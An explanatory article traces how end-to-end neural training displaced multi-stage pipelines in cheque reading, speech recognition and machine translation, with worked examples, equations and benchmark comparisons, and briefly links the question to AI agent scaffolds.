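# How end-to-end learning replaced engineered pipelines in earlier AI fields, and what that predicts for AI agents

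## What a pipeline is and what "end-to-end" means

In artificial intelligence, a pipeline is a chain of stages that engineers design or train separately, where each stage's output is the next one's input. For decades this was the normal way to make a computer recognise speech, translate a text, find objects in a photograph, parse a sentence or steer a car. Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts from examples. They have since replaced the whole chain in some fields and parts of it in others, though in a few places the old stages survive almost intact. The newer approach is usually called "end-to-end", but researchers and companies use the phrase in several senses, and a system can be end-to-end in one sense and not in another.

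### A machine that reads cheques

A machine that reads the amount on a cheque can work in four stages. The first finds the rectangle of the image that contains the amount. The second cuts that rectangle into single characters, and the third identifies each character. The fourth joins the characters into an amount and rejects strings, such as "3$0.0", that nobody would write on a cheque. The output that one stage passes to the next is called an intermediate representation. In this machine, the intermediate representations are the rectangle, a row of small images, and a row of characters. The designers fixed the form of each one before the machine read any cheques.

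In older designs, a programmer also had to decide what the stage that names characters should measure in each small image, such as its height relative to its width, the number of closed loops or the number of loose stroke ends. A measurement that a person chooses and programs is called a hand-engineered feature. A general-purpose classifier then learned which measurements go with which digit. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that these features took up most of the design effort, that they largely determined the accuracy, and that engineers had to redesign them for each new problem.

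The example is only slightly simplified. LeCun and colleagues built a commercial cheque reader with the same stages, and American banks began using it in 1996. Its character stage was a neural network that worked from the pixels and learned its own features. The other stages still contained many hand-written procedures, including one that dropped imaginary lines through the ink to find places to cut.

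### How errors compound

Suppose the two zeros in "300" touch, and the cutting stage leaves them as one piece. The character stage reads that piece as a single "0", so the amount becomes $30. The last stage accepts this because $30 is a valid amount for a cheque. This is called error propagation, where later stages use an early stage's mistake as correct input and cannot undo it.

The standard way to estimate a pipeline's accuracy is to multiply the accuracies of its stages. If each of four stages is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Ten such stages give about 60%, and twenty about 36%. For the four-stage chain to reach 95%, each stage would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

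The 81% figure assumes that the stages fail independently, which is a strong assumption. Suppose each of the four stages, given correct input, goes wrong on 5 cheques in every 100. The machine would then read 80% of cheques correctly if no two stages ever failed on the same cheque, and 95% if all four failed on the same five, so 81% is near the bottom of the possible range. Real systems probably do somewhat better than 81%, because bad handwriting tends to be hard for every stage at once.

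The calculation also assumes that any error ruins the result, which is often false. *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (Wang, Acero and Chelba, 2003) describes a flight-enquiry system that transcribed "a flight that flies from Memphis to Tacoma" as "a flight the flights from Memphis to Tacoma". The error was harmless because the system needed only the two cities, which it transcribed correctly.

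Other errors are serious, but a later stage can correct them if it has enough information. A cheque states its amount twice, in digits and in words, so a stage that read the words "three hundred" could correct the $30. An early stage can also pass on several candidates instead of one. LeCun and colleagues did this throughout their reader. The cutting stage proposed many possible cuts, the character stage scored every resulting piece, and the program waited until the end to pick the reading with the best total score. Generating and comparing many candidates at the time of use, before choosing one, is called search.

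Speech translation gives the clearest example of how much a single early choice can throw away. The usual pipeline is a cascade, in which each stage is itself a complete trained model, with a speech recogniser feeding a translator. In *When End-to-End is Overkill*, Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) translated each of a recogniser's five best guesses at a sentence. The top guess gave the best translation only about 45% of the time. In one case the top guess was "an immutable distributed lecture", while the correct word, "ledger", appeared further down the list, so a cascade that forwards only the top guess would never pass "ledger" to the translator.

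Errors in an early stage can greatly reduce the quality of the final output. Kumar, Post and colleagues (2014) translated Spanish telephone conversations into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human reference translations. Their translator scored 63 on correct transcripts but 31 on automatic transcripts with a word error rate of 40%. Giving the translator a network of alternative transcripts helped, as did training it on the speech recogniser's faulty output.

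### Each stage has its own score

Even if errors never compounded, pipelines would have another weakness. Engineers tune each stage to its own score, which is only a proxy for the result users care about. For example, a speech recogniser's word error rate counts every wrong word equally, though some words may matter much more than others to the translation stage that follows.

He, Deng and Acero (2011), in *Why Word Error Rate Is Not a Good Metric*, measured this mismatch on an English lecture that their system translated into Chinese. One setting of the recogniser controlled how far it favoured fluent English over the closest match to the sound. As they turned the setting up past the point with the fewest word errors, the word error rate rose from 19.6% to 24.5%, but the translation improved by 1.2 BLEU points. For example, the speaker said "wanna", and the less accurate transcript had "want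 to", which counts as two errors. The translator had learned from formal text, where "want to" is common, so it translated the wrong transcript correctly.

That test covered only about half an hour of one lecture, so its exact figures deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues had found the same divergence eight years earlier on a different task. They took a speech recogniser and replaced the part that estimates which word sequences are likely with one trained to extract the meaning of flight enquiries. Word errors rose from 8.2% to 12.0%, but errors in the details the system had to extract, such as the departure city, fell from 11.6% to 9.8%. With a better-matched recogniser, the gain on those details nearly vanished (9.0% against 8.8%), although the system still identified the type of request much more reliably. The size of the mismatch evidently depends on the system, but both experiments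 show that a better stage does not always make a better pipeline.

### Sending the final error back through every stage

The obvious remedy is to adjust every stage to improve the final result. He and colleagues did this on a small scale by tuning three settings of the recogniser to raise the translation score. They left the translator unchanged and gained a full BLEU point. End-to-end training extends the idea to all the learned parts of a system, which may have millions of adjustable weights or more.

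Two toy stages illustrate the method. The first multiplies its input by a weight *a*, currently 3, and the second multiplies the result by a weight *b*, currently 0.5. An input of 2 becomes 6 and then 3, but the correct output is 4. Raising *b* by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.06. Raising *a* by 0.01 would raise the intermediate value by 0.02, which the second stage would halve, so the output would rise by 0.01. Training therefore increases both weights slightly, *b* six times as much as *a*, and moves on to the next example. The training example includes no correct value for the first stage's output, so the correction to *a* is worked out from the final error, through the second stage.

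In a longer chain the same calculation runs backwards from the end. Write E for the final error, xₙ for the output of stage n and wₙ for its weights. Then

∂E/∂wₙ = ∂E/∂xₙ · ∂xₙ/∂wₙ

∂E/∂xₙ₋₁ = ∂E/∂xₙ · ∂xₙ/∂xₙ₋₁

The first line gives how much the final error changes when the stage's own weights change slightly, which shows the direction in which to adjust them. The second gives how much the error changes when the stage's input changes slightly, which is used to adjust the stage before it. This procedure is backpropagation, and the quantities it passes back are gradients.

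End-to-end training works only if every stage is differentiable, meaning roughly that a small change in its weights or input produces a small, calculable change in its output. A stage that outputs only "this is a 7" is not differentiable. A small change to an earlier stage's weights usually leaves the 7 unchanged, so training gets no useful information about how to correct those weights. LeCun and colleagues avoided this problem by having their stages pass on scored alternatives, because scores can change slightly.

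End-to-end training also needs a way to measure the final error. For a system that reads cheques, the error is the difference between the amount it reads and the amount a person recorded. In imitation learning, where a system learns to reproduce recorded human actions, it is the difference between the system's action and the human's. Reinforcement learning uses no recorded answers and instead rewards the system based on the outcomes of its own actions.

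The gain from joint training varied between systems. In a handwriting recogniser that LeCun and colleagues tested on 881 words, training the stages together cut word errors from 4.6% to 3.2%, or from about 41 words to 28. Joint training made little difference in the cheque reader, where it adjusted only a small subset of the weights. The cheque reader read 82% of printed business cheques correctly, against 68% for its predecessor at the same 1% error rate, but LeCun and colleagues credited a larger character network with more training data, better use of the grammar of amounts, and easier tuning.

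*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) argues that end-to-end learning throws away the designer's knowledge of how a problem divides up, because nothing forces a module to learn its intended role. Glasmachers tested the method on chains of tiny networks, each of which only had to copy its input, one of ten symbols. Each extra module made training take roughly ten times longer, and with five modules, eight out of ten runs failed to finish within a billion steps. He designed these modules to strain the method, and engineers were already training far deeper networks at the time. Still, the experiment shows that making every stage differentiable does not guarantee that the stages will learn together.

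### The senses of "end-to-end"

So far "end-to-end" has described a way of training, but the term has other uses. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) argues that the term "lacks distinction in many ways" and lists eight things it might mean. Some are specific to speech, such as whether the system spells words out of letters or draws on a fixed vocabulary. Five apply to almost any field, and the cheque reader of the 1990s shows that a system can be end-to-end in some of these senses but not others.

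| Sense | What it requires | The cheque reader of LeCun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | One model with no separate components | No: it kept distinct stages |
| Joint training | One final objective adjusts all the learned parts | In part: it adjusted a small subset of the weights |
| One kind of data | Only raw inputs paired with final answers | No: it also needed labelled images of single characters |
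| Training from scratch | No part begins with earlier training | No: the character network had already trained on 500,000 images |
| No outside knowledge | No dictionaries, grammars or similar aids | No: it used a grammar of valid amounts |

Few systems satisfy every row, and it is not clear that they should. Insisting on one kind of data, for instance, means giving up large, cheap collections of other kinds. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) suggests extending traditional models instead of replacing them, for example by using end-to-end training as a final round of adjustment. That would count as joint training but not training from scratch.

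The most troublesome confusion is between training a system's parts together and building the system as a single model. In a March 2025 interview reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of the driverless-taxi company Waymo said that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." In Waymo's own system, one module locates the objects around the car, another interprets the scene as a whole, and a third uses both outputs to predict what the car should do. Training uses the error in that prediction to adjust the other two modules as well. Programmers once decided what to record about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its indicator was on, but in Waymo's system training determines what to record. Slides that Waymo presented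 in 2026 still show all three modules.

End-to-end training adjusts all the learned parts of a system together to improve performance on the final task, whether or not the system has modules. A single-network system maps raw input to final output with no designed intermediate result. A hybrid system is a pipeline that keeps its overall design but uses learned networks for some of the stages. Speech recognition went through a hybrid period. According to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, neural networks replaced older statistical models inside the recogniser years before researchers gave up the division into parts.

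An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps to reach a goal. Language models predict text, and large ones do it well enough to follow instructions. Engineers build a scaffold of prompts, planning steps, memory, routing and checks around the agent's model, much as they built pipelines in the older fields. The same questions therefore arise about whether training will take over the scaffold's functions too, and if so, which ones.

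## How one network replaced the speech recognition pipeline

Over about a decade, speech recognition went from a chain of separately designed stages to hybrid systems and then to a single network. Several of the old parts have since come back as additions to the network.

### The classical recogniser

*The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2008) describes a design that almost every large-vocabulary recogniser of the time shared. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM had laid its foundations in the 1970s.

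Suppose someone says "stop that". The first stage cuts the sound into windows of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. In each window it measures the energy in about 20 frequency bands, spaced roughly as the human ear spaces them. It then takes the logarithm of each energy, applies a transform that smooths the result, and adds figures for how fast each measurement is changing. One second of speech becomes 100 lists of about 40 numbers, which are hand-engineered features.

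Call this sequence of lists Y and a candidate sentence w. The recogniser needs the sentence with the highest probability given the sound, P(w | Y). That is hard to estimate directly, so engineers turned it round with Bayes' rule:

P(w | Y) = p(Y | w) · P(w) / p(Y)

The term p(Y) is the same for every candidate and cannot affect the choice, which leaves

ŵ = arg max over w of p(Y | w) · P(w)

The rule splits the job between two models that engineers could build from different data. The acoustic model supplies p(Y | w), how likely the sound Y is if the speaker said w. The word-sequence model, an early and simple kind of language model, supplies P(w), how likely anyone is to say w. In practice, engineers multiplied the logarithm of P(w) by a constant found by trial, typically between 8 and 20. When He, Deng and Acero accepted more word errors and got better translations, they were adjusting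 a setting of this kind.

The acoustic model worked with phones, the basic sounds of a language. English has about 40, and the word "bat" uses three. A pronunciation dictionary listed the phones in each word. For each phone the system had a hidden Markov model, usually with three states in a row for roughly the start, middle and end of the sound. Every 10 milliseconds the model either stayed in its state or moved to the next, with set probabilities, so it stayed in each state longer when someone spoke slowly. Each state also had its own probability distribution over the features, built by adding several bell curves (a Gaussian mixture). The probability of one path through the states was the product of all these probabilities along the way, and the system added up the probabilities of all the paths.

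A phone sounds different depending on its neighbours. The "oo" of "mood" differs from the "oo" of "cool", and the "p" in "stop that" loses its burst of air because of the consonant that follows. Engineers therefore wanted a separate model of each phone for every pair of neighbours. With 40 phones that makes 64,000 models (40³), too many for the training data, so they used a decision tree to group similar states according to features such as whether the next sound is nasal. A typical system had between 1,000 and 10,000 shared states.

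The much simpler word-sequence model estimated each word's probability from the few words before it, by counting how often they occurred together in a large collection of text. Finally, a decoder searched through possible sentences, dropped unlikely ones early, and output the one with the best combined score.

Much of this pipeline was already machine learning, since algorithms fitted the bell curves and counted the words. But people wrote the dictionary and chose the features, the phones and the questions in the decision tree.

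### A network takes over the acoustic stage

Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network that estimates which of the shared states each slice of sound belongs to. They kept the states and the hidden Markov models. On telephone conversations from the Switchboard benchmark, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, about a third fewer errors. The older system was a strong baseline, because its builders had already trained its bell curves to separate correct transcripts from incorrect ones.

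Networks of this kind often depended on the systems they replaced. To train one, engineers needed a state label for each slice of a recording, which they could get by running an older Gaussian recogniser over speech with known transcripts. Other networks replaced the word counts. The dictionary, the phones and the decoder stayed, so the result was a hybrid system.

### Training without an alignment

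The main obstacle to a single network was alignment. A training example is a recording and its transcript, and nobody has marked which slice of sound goes with which letter. Some letters may not have a correct alignment. Prabhavalkar and colleagues point out that it is unclear which moment of the word "knife" belongs to the silent "k".

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues proposed in 2006, avoids the problem by considering every possible alignment. At each time step the network outputs a probability for each letter and for one extra symbol, the blank. An alignment picks one symbol per step. To turn it into text, merge each run of identical letters and then delete the blanks. Prabhavalkar and colleagues give an example for the word "see" over ten steps, with dashes for blanks:

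s – – e e – e e – –

Merging the runs leaves s – e – e –, and deleting the blanks leaves "see". Without the blank between them, the two groups of "e" would merge and the text would be "se".

Many other alignments also give "see", such as s s s e – e e e e e. Over ten steps there are 924 of them. CTC defines the probability of a transcript C, given a recording X, as the sum over all such alignments:

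P(C | X) = Σ_A ∏ₜ P(aₜ | hₜ)

Here A runs over the alignments that reduce to C, aₜ is the symbol at step t, and hₜ is the network's internal representation of the sound at that step. The product gives the probability of one alignment, and the sum adds the probabilities of all of them. Training adjusts the weights to raise this total for the correct transcript. Because the formula contains only multiplication and addition, it is differentiable, so gradients can pass back through the whole network without anyone supplying an alignment.

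Real recordings have far too many alignments to list, so the calculation uses the forward-backward algorithm. Speech researchers already used this algorithm to add up the paths through a hidden Markov model, and CTC kept it even though it made the phones and the dictionary unnecessary.

CTC's weakness is that it multiplies the probabilities of the choices at each step, which treats those choices as independent of one another once the sound is known. Suppose a recording could be either "their" or "there". The network might give even odds to "i" and "r" as the fourth letter, and to "r" and "e" as the fifth. Ignoring blanks, "their", "there", "theie" and "therr" would then each have a probability of one quarter.

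Graves's transducer, from 2012, removes this assumption by adding a second network whose input is the text produced so far. It still goes through the recording in order, and at each step it can output several symbols or none before moving on. Attention models have no explicit alignment. They process the whole recording and then produce the text one symbol at a time, computing a new weighted average over all moments of the sound for each symbol. Attention came from machine translation, where words change order between languages. Li (2021) notes in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* that speech and its transcript run in the same order, so an attention model has to learn this ordering, which is built into a transducer. The standard remedy is to train the attention model on the CTC objective at the same time.

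The first stage of the old recogniser remained in use. *Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition for Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018) describes a transducer that Google built for phones. Its input was still the energy in frequency bands spaced like those of the ear, measured every 10 milliseconds over 25-millisecond windows. The recogniser was therefore not strictly end-to-end, because it kept this one intermediate representation that people had designed.

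### How much the single network gained

Prabhavalkar and colleagues compare the best published hybrids with the best end-to-end systems on two standard benchmarks, LibriSpeech (audiobook recordings) and Switchboard (telephone conversations).

| Test | Best hybrid, word error rate | Best end-to-end, word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| LibriSpeech, harder recordings | 4.9% | 3.7% |
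| Switchboard, 300 hours of training speech | 6.6% | 5.4% |

The end-to-end systems made 18% to 24% fewer errors, a smaller gain than Seide and colleagues got from replacing a single stage. These figures compare records set by different teams, so the architecture may not explain the whole gain. One of the largest improvements in the end-to-end results came in 2019 from SpecAugment, a technique that hides parts of each training recording and also improves hybrids.

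End-to-end models had a clearer advantage in simplicity. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (Hussein, Watanabe and Ali, 2021) reported a 12.5% error rate on Arabic broadcasts with an end-to-end model. The previous record, 13.2%, came from a combination of more than 30 hybrid systems.

The same paper points out that engineers had learned to train the acoustic networks in hybrids on objectives close to the word error rate. CTC and attention models maximise the probability of the correct transcript, which is only a proxy for the word error rate. The single network's advantage therefore probably did not come only from training directly for the final goal, which is the usual argument for end-to-end training.

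The performance of end-to-end models depended heavily on the amount of training data. Hussein and colleagues credit Deep Speech 2, an early end-to-end system that the Chinese company Baidu built in 2015, with competitive results on simple material such as read newspaper text. In 2018, Google researchers wrote that end-to-end models could beat hybrids when trained on 10,000 hours or more of speech. That was evidently not a fixed threshold, since the system that set the Switchboard record in the table was trained on 300 hours. But Prabhavalkar and colleagues found in 2023 that end-to-end models still did badly in languages and settings with little data. These models also needed many more passes through their training data than comparable classical systems.

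### Why companies waited

Li, Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft wrote in *High-Accuracy and Low-Latency Speech Recognition...* (2020) that hybrids "continue to dominate in industry". They argued that the hybrids researchers used as baselines could still improve a great deal, and showed this by training one on 65,000 hours of speech. Its new acoustic network produced a transcript immediately, then corrected it using another 240 milliseconds of sound. They also trained it to imitate a stronger combination of models that was too slow to deploy. Across 13 kinds of use, the word error rate fell from 13.01% to 9.34%.

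The experiment included no end-to-end model, so it shows that the usual baseline was weak, not that hybrids were better. Li and colleagues also said they were working on end-to-end replacements. A year later Jinyu Li, the paper's first author, wrote that end-to-end models had the best results on most benchmarks while hybrids still ran a large share of commercial services. Besides being accurate, commercial services have to show words while the user is still talking, deliver the final text quickly, and adapt to particular speakers and subjects. Engineers had spent decades making hybrids good at these things.

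Companies chose among end-to-end models largely by whether they could produce text immediately. Google had shown by 2018 that an attention model could beat a conventional recogniser, but the model had to process the whole utterance before producing any text. Transducers can produce text as the sound arrives, so they became the industry's usual choice. They still tended to delay a word until more sound had resolved any ambiguity, and researchers had to devise training methods to reduce the delay.

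Google put its first streaming end-to-end recogniser into a product in 2019, on the Pixel 4 phone. *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model...* (Sainath, He and colleagues, 2020) compared a system of this kind with Google's conventional server-based recogniser. The end-to-end system used a transducer to propose transcripts and an attention model to rescore them. On about 14,000 voice searches, it got 6.1% of words wrong, against 6.6% for the server-based recogniser. It also closed the microphone slightly sooner after the user stopped talking.

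The two systems differed far more in size than in accuracy. The phone system took up 0.18 gigabytes. On the server, the acoustic model took up 0.1 gigabytes, the pronunciation model 2.2, and the two word-sequence models 4.9 and 80. A company that wanted to recognize speech on the phone, without sending audio to a server, would have had a strong reason to switch even if accuracy had stayed the same.

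Dropping the dictionary hurt recognition of some accents, because a dictionary can list several pronunciations of a word. Before Google added accented speech to the training data, the new model did worse than the server model on four of six accents, including Indian English (an error rate of 24.7% against 23.9%). After the addition, its error rate on Indian English fell to 17.8%, and it was ahead on four accents, level on Kenyan English and slightly behind on South African English. The added recordings mostly made up for the missing dictionary, but people had to collect and transcribe them.

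For the Pixel 6 in 2021, Google improved the networks again and used a phone processor designed for them. Prabhavalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked on these systems, describe the result as Google's best recogniser up to then and significantly better than the large server model.

### The parts that came back

The Pixel 6 recogniser also included a new form of the old word-sequence model, a separate neural language model that rescored the transcripts to improve accuracy on rare names. A language model can learn from any text, whereas an end-to-end recogniser learns only from recordings with transcripts. Google's conventional system had used about a trillion words of text. A separate model is also easier to replace when the subject changes from, say, medicine to law.

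The simplest way to attach one is to add its score to the recogniser's:

score(C) = log P(C | X) + γ · log P(C)

The constant γ sets the language model's influence, much like the constant that engineers once tuned in the classical decoder. The recogniser has already learned from its transcripts which word sequences are likely, so adding a language model's score counts that knowledge twice. To correct for this, researchers can estimate the recogniser's internal language model and subtract its score before adding the external one. This subtraction corresponds to dividing P(C | X) by P(C), which by Bayes' rule gives a quantity proportional to p(X | C), the acoustic term of the classical decision rule. It therefore approximately restores the separation between acoustic model and language model that the single network had removed.

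He and colleagues also brought back lists of names, because their phone recogniser did badly on requests that depended on the user's own contacts, songs and apps. They raised the scores of phrases on the user's lists while the recogniser searched for the best transcript. The error rate fell from 15.9% to 6.4% on real requests to call or text a contact, and from 20.0% to 3.4% on synthetic requests for songs.

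The network was worse than the conventional recogniser at transcribing numbers. When a user said "call two double three four", it wrote "2 double 3 4" instead of 2334. The conventional recogniser used hand-written rules to convert such phrases. On a synthetic test of numbers, its error rate was 6.8%, against 22.8% for the network. Google's engineers could have added similar rules to the network, but to keep the system small they trained it on five million spoken examples generated with a speech synthesiser. The network's error rate on the numbers test fell to 4.3%, while its error rate on ordinary voice searches rose from 6.8% to 7.0%.

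The difference may arise because the conventions for writing numbers are the same for every user and rarely change, so a network can learn them once. A contact list differs from phone to phone and may change after training, so the recogniser has to get it from outside the network.

### Recognisers in 2026

Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) run the *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public comparison that covered 86 speech recognisers from 26 organisations by March 2026. They group the open models by encoder, the network that processes the sound, and decoder, which produces the text. None of their categories is a hidden Markov model. The table gives the most accurate open model of each decoder type on short English recordings, with its speed in seconds of audio transcribed per second of computing.

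| Decoder | Open models | Most accurate | Word error rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (an attention-based network) | 32 | Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 |
| Pretrained large language model | 12 | IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | 5.52% | 280 |
| Transducer | 8 | NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| CTC | 26 | NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40% | 2,730 |

CTC is still common twenty years after Graves and colleagues proposed it, mainly where speed matters more than the last point or two of accuracy. About a third of the open models on the leaderboard reuse the encoder or design of Whisper, an attention-based recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI trained Whisper on a very large multilingual collection of loosely checked transcripts, and it handles up to 99 languages in 30-second windows. Whisper itself is no longer near the top in English, where its third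 large version has an error rate of 7.44%.

Six of the ten most accurate systems use a large language model as the decoder. *ParaASR* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one, in which an encoder with 0.6 billion weights turns the sound into one vector every 80 milliseconds. A small adapter converts these vectors into input for the decoder, a language model with 4 billion weights, which produces the transcript. The system can process half an hour of speech in one pass. On LibriSpeech its error rates are 1.38% and 3.16%, against 2.3% and 4.9% for the best hybrids in the survey by Prabhavalkar and colleagues. Training on text helps the decoder distinguish words that sound alike, but decoders of this kind can also output words that nobody spoke.

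ParaASR is a neural network that turns audio features into text, but its developers did not train all its parts together. They took the encoder from an earlier model and kept it frozen throughout, while the decoder had learned from text before it processed any speech. Training then had several stages, each with its own data. For long recordings, Lin and colleagues had three other recognisers transcribe each clip and accepted a word or character only where at least two agreed. Most of the system's weights are in the part that models text, just as the word-sequence models took up 85 of the 87 gigabytes in Google's old server.

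## How neural networks replaced phrase-based machine translation

Translation switched to neural networks faster than speech recognition did. In 2014 almost every strong translation system was a statistical pipeline. By the end of 2016 neural networks had won most of the contests in the field's main annual competition, and Google was using one in its public translation service. In the 2020s, general language models in turn displaced the networks built only for translation.

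### The phrase-based system

*Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) described the design that dominated the next decade. A "phrase" here is any run of neighbouring words, so "buys a" counts. Translations got worse when the system kept only phrases a grammarian would recognise.

The system learned from a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. Nobody had marked which words corresponded, so the first stage, word alignment, inferred this from the sentence pairs. For example, a corpus might contain only "la voiture / the car" and "la maison / the house". The program starts by treating both French words in a pair as equally likely sources of each English word, so it splits the credit for "car" evenly between "la" and "voiture". It then re-estimates how often each French word produces each English one. "La" occurs in both pairs,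 so its probability is divided among three English words, while that of "voiture" is divided between two. On the second pass, "voiture" therefore gets two thirds of the credit for "car", and its share keeps rising with further passes.

The program collected every pair of phrases from the aligned sentences in which no word was aligned to a word outside the pair. These pairs formed the phrase table, which often had millions of entries. The basic score of an entry was a relative frequency. If "voiture" occurred 1,000 times and was paired with "car" 700 times, the entry for that pair scored 0.7.

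Two further models scored the output. A reordering model penalised jumps between parts of the source sentence, and a target-language model estimated how likely the English was, using the same kind of word counts as a classical speech recogniser. A decoder built translations from left to right, tracking which source words it had covered and dropping weak candidates.

To rank a candidate translation e of a source sentence f, the decoder added up its feature scores hₖ, each multiplied by a weight λₖ:

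score(e, f) = Σₖ λₖ · hₖ(e, f)

In this example, the French sentence is "elle achète une voiture rouge", and the phrase table has no entry for "voiture rouge" as a unit. The scores below are invented. The translation and language scores are logarithms of probabilities, so numbers nearer zero are better. The reordering score is minus the number of source words jumped over. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.8.

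| Candidate | Translation (×1) | Reordering (×0.5) | Language (×0.8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she buys a car red | −1.5 | 0 | −16 | −14.3 |
| she buys a red car | −1.5 | −3 | −11 | −11.8 |
| she buys one red car | −3.6 | −3 | −13 | −15.5 |

The first two candidates have the same phrase-table score. The wrong one, "she buys a car red", has a better reordering score because it keeps the French word order, but the language model score outweighs that advantage. With a reordering weight of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the wrong candidate would have won.

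The weights therefore mattered a great deal. Engineers chose them with the method from *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003), which looks for the weights that give the finished translations the best quality score. This was a very limited form of end-to-end training, since it adjusted perhaps a dozen weights and left the millions of entries in the phrase table, which were computed from counts, unchanged.

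### Neural scores in the old decoder

Phrase-based systems scored translations with a weighted sum of features, and the first neural networks in translation were added as extra features in that sum. *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Devlin, Zbib and colleagues, 2014) trained a network to predict each English word from the three English words before it and a window of eleven source words. An ordinary language model doesn't use the source sentence. On Arabic to English, the new feature added 3.0 BLEU points to a strong system that already contained a neural language model.

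In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues used neural networks to rescore the phrase table. One network compressed a source phrase into a list of numbers, and a second used those numbers to estimate how likely the target phrase was. On English to French, the BLEU score rose from 33.3 to 33.9, and to 34.6 when a neural language model was also added.

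In both cases the alignments, phrases and decoder remained. Speech recognition used similar hybrid systems for most of a decade, but in translation a single-network system arrived within months, built from nearly the same parts as the Cho model.

### One network, and its bottleneck

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, applied the two-network idea to whole sentences. The encoder takes in the source sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each word. The decoder starts from the final state and produces the translation one word at a time, with each choice depending on that state and on the words produced so far:

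P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Training raises the probability that the system assigns to the human translation. The system doesn't need a phrase table, a separate reordering model, or word alignments.

In 2014, five such networks together scored 34.8 BLEU on the same English–French test, against 33.3 for the phrase-based baseline. The best published system still scored higher, at 37.0. The networks also did better when they only re-ranked the baseline's 1,000 best candidate translations (36.5) than when they translated alone.

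The design also had a weakness, because the final state held 8,000 numbers whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Sutskever and colleagues found that feeding in the source sentence backwards raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. They couldn't fully explain the gain, but thought it helped that reversal put the first source words close to the first words of the output. Such a large gain from reversing the input suggests that the network carried information poorly from one end of the sentence to the other.

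Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers hⱼ for every source word. Before producing output word i, the decoder compares its own current state sᵢ₋₁ with each of these lists, using a small network a that learns along with everything else:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

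cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The second line turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third takes a weighted average of the encoder's lists, which the decoder uses to choose the next word. When the output so far is "she buys a", the weights might be 0.85 on "rouge", 0.10 on "voiture" and almost nothing elsewhere, so the next word is "red". For the word after that, most of the weight moves back to "voiture". This mechanism, called attention, replaces the separate steps for word alignment and reordering. Every step is differentiable, so training on the translation error also trains the alignment.

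On English to French, attention raised the network's score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5, still well below the phrase-based system's 33.3. But the network's vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most frequent words of each language. On sentences without unknown words, it scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6, although the phrase-based system was also trained on a large extra collection of French text. The network with attention maintained its quality on long sentences, where the version without attention deteriorated badly.

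Two methods from Edinburgh fixed most of the remaining problems. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) split rare words into frequent fragments, so that a network with a limited vocabulary could still produce any word. They also made use of target-language text that had no translation, which phrase-based systems had used in their language models. They translated this text into the source language with a reverse system and trained the network on the resulting pairs.

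### The turning point

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a competition in which every team translates the same new texts and people judge the results. In 2015 the only purely neural system, from Montreal, was competitive, but traditional systems did better overall. In 2016 the Edinburgh group was best or tied for best in seven of the eight translation directions it entered, among systems trained only on the permitted data. By 2017 nearly all entries were neural.

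Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016) examined where the gain came from in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*. They counted the changes professional translators made when correcting German machine translations of English talks. The neural output needed 26% less correction than the best phrase-based system's. It had 17% fewer errors in word choice, 19% fewer in word endings and about 50% fewer in word order. Errors in verb placement fell by 70%. German often puts the verb at the end of a clause, far from its position in English, and phrase-based systems handle this poorly because they penalise jumps and rely on counts of short word sequences. However, the neural system's lead shrank as sentences got longer.

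Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016), in *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*, compared neural and phrase-based translation in all 30 directions between the six official languages of the United Nations, using about 11 million sentences for each. The neural system matched or beat the phrase-based one in all but two directions, French to Spanish and Russian to English. It led by 7 to 9 BLEU points in some directions involving Chinese. The comparison used automatic scores and repetitive UN documents, so it is better evidence that the advantage held across many language pairs than of how large it would be on other kinds of text.

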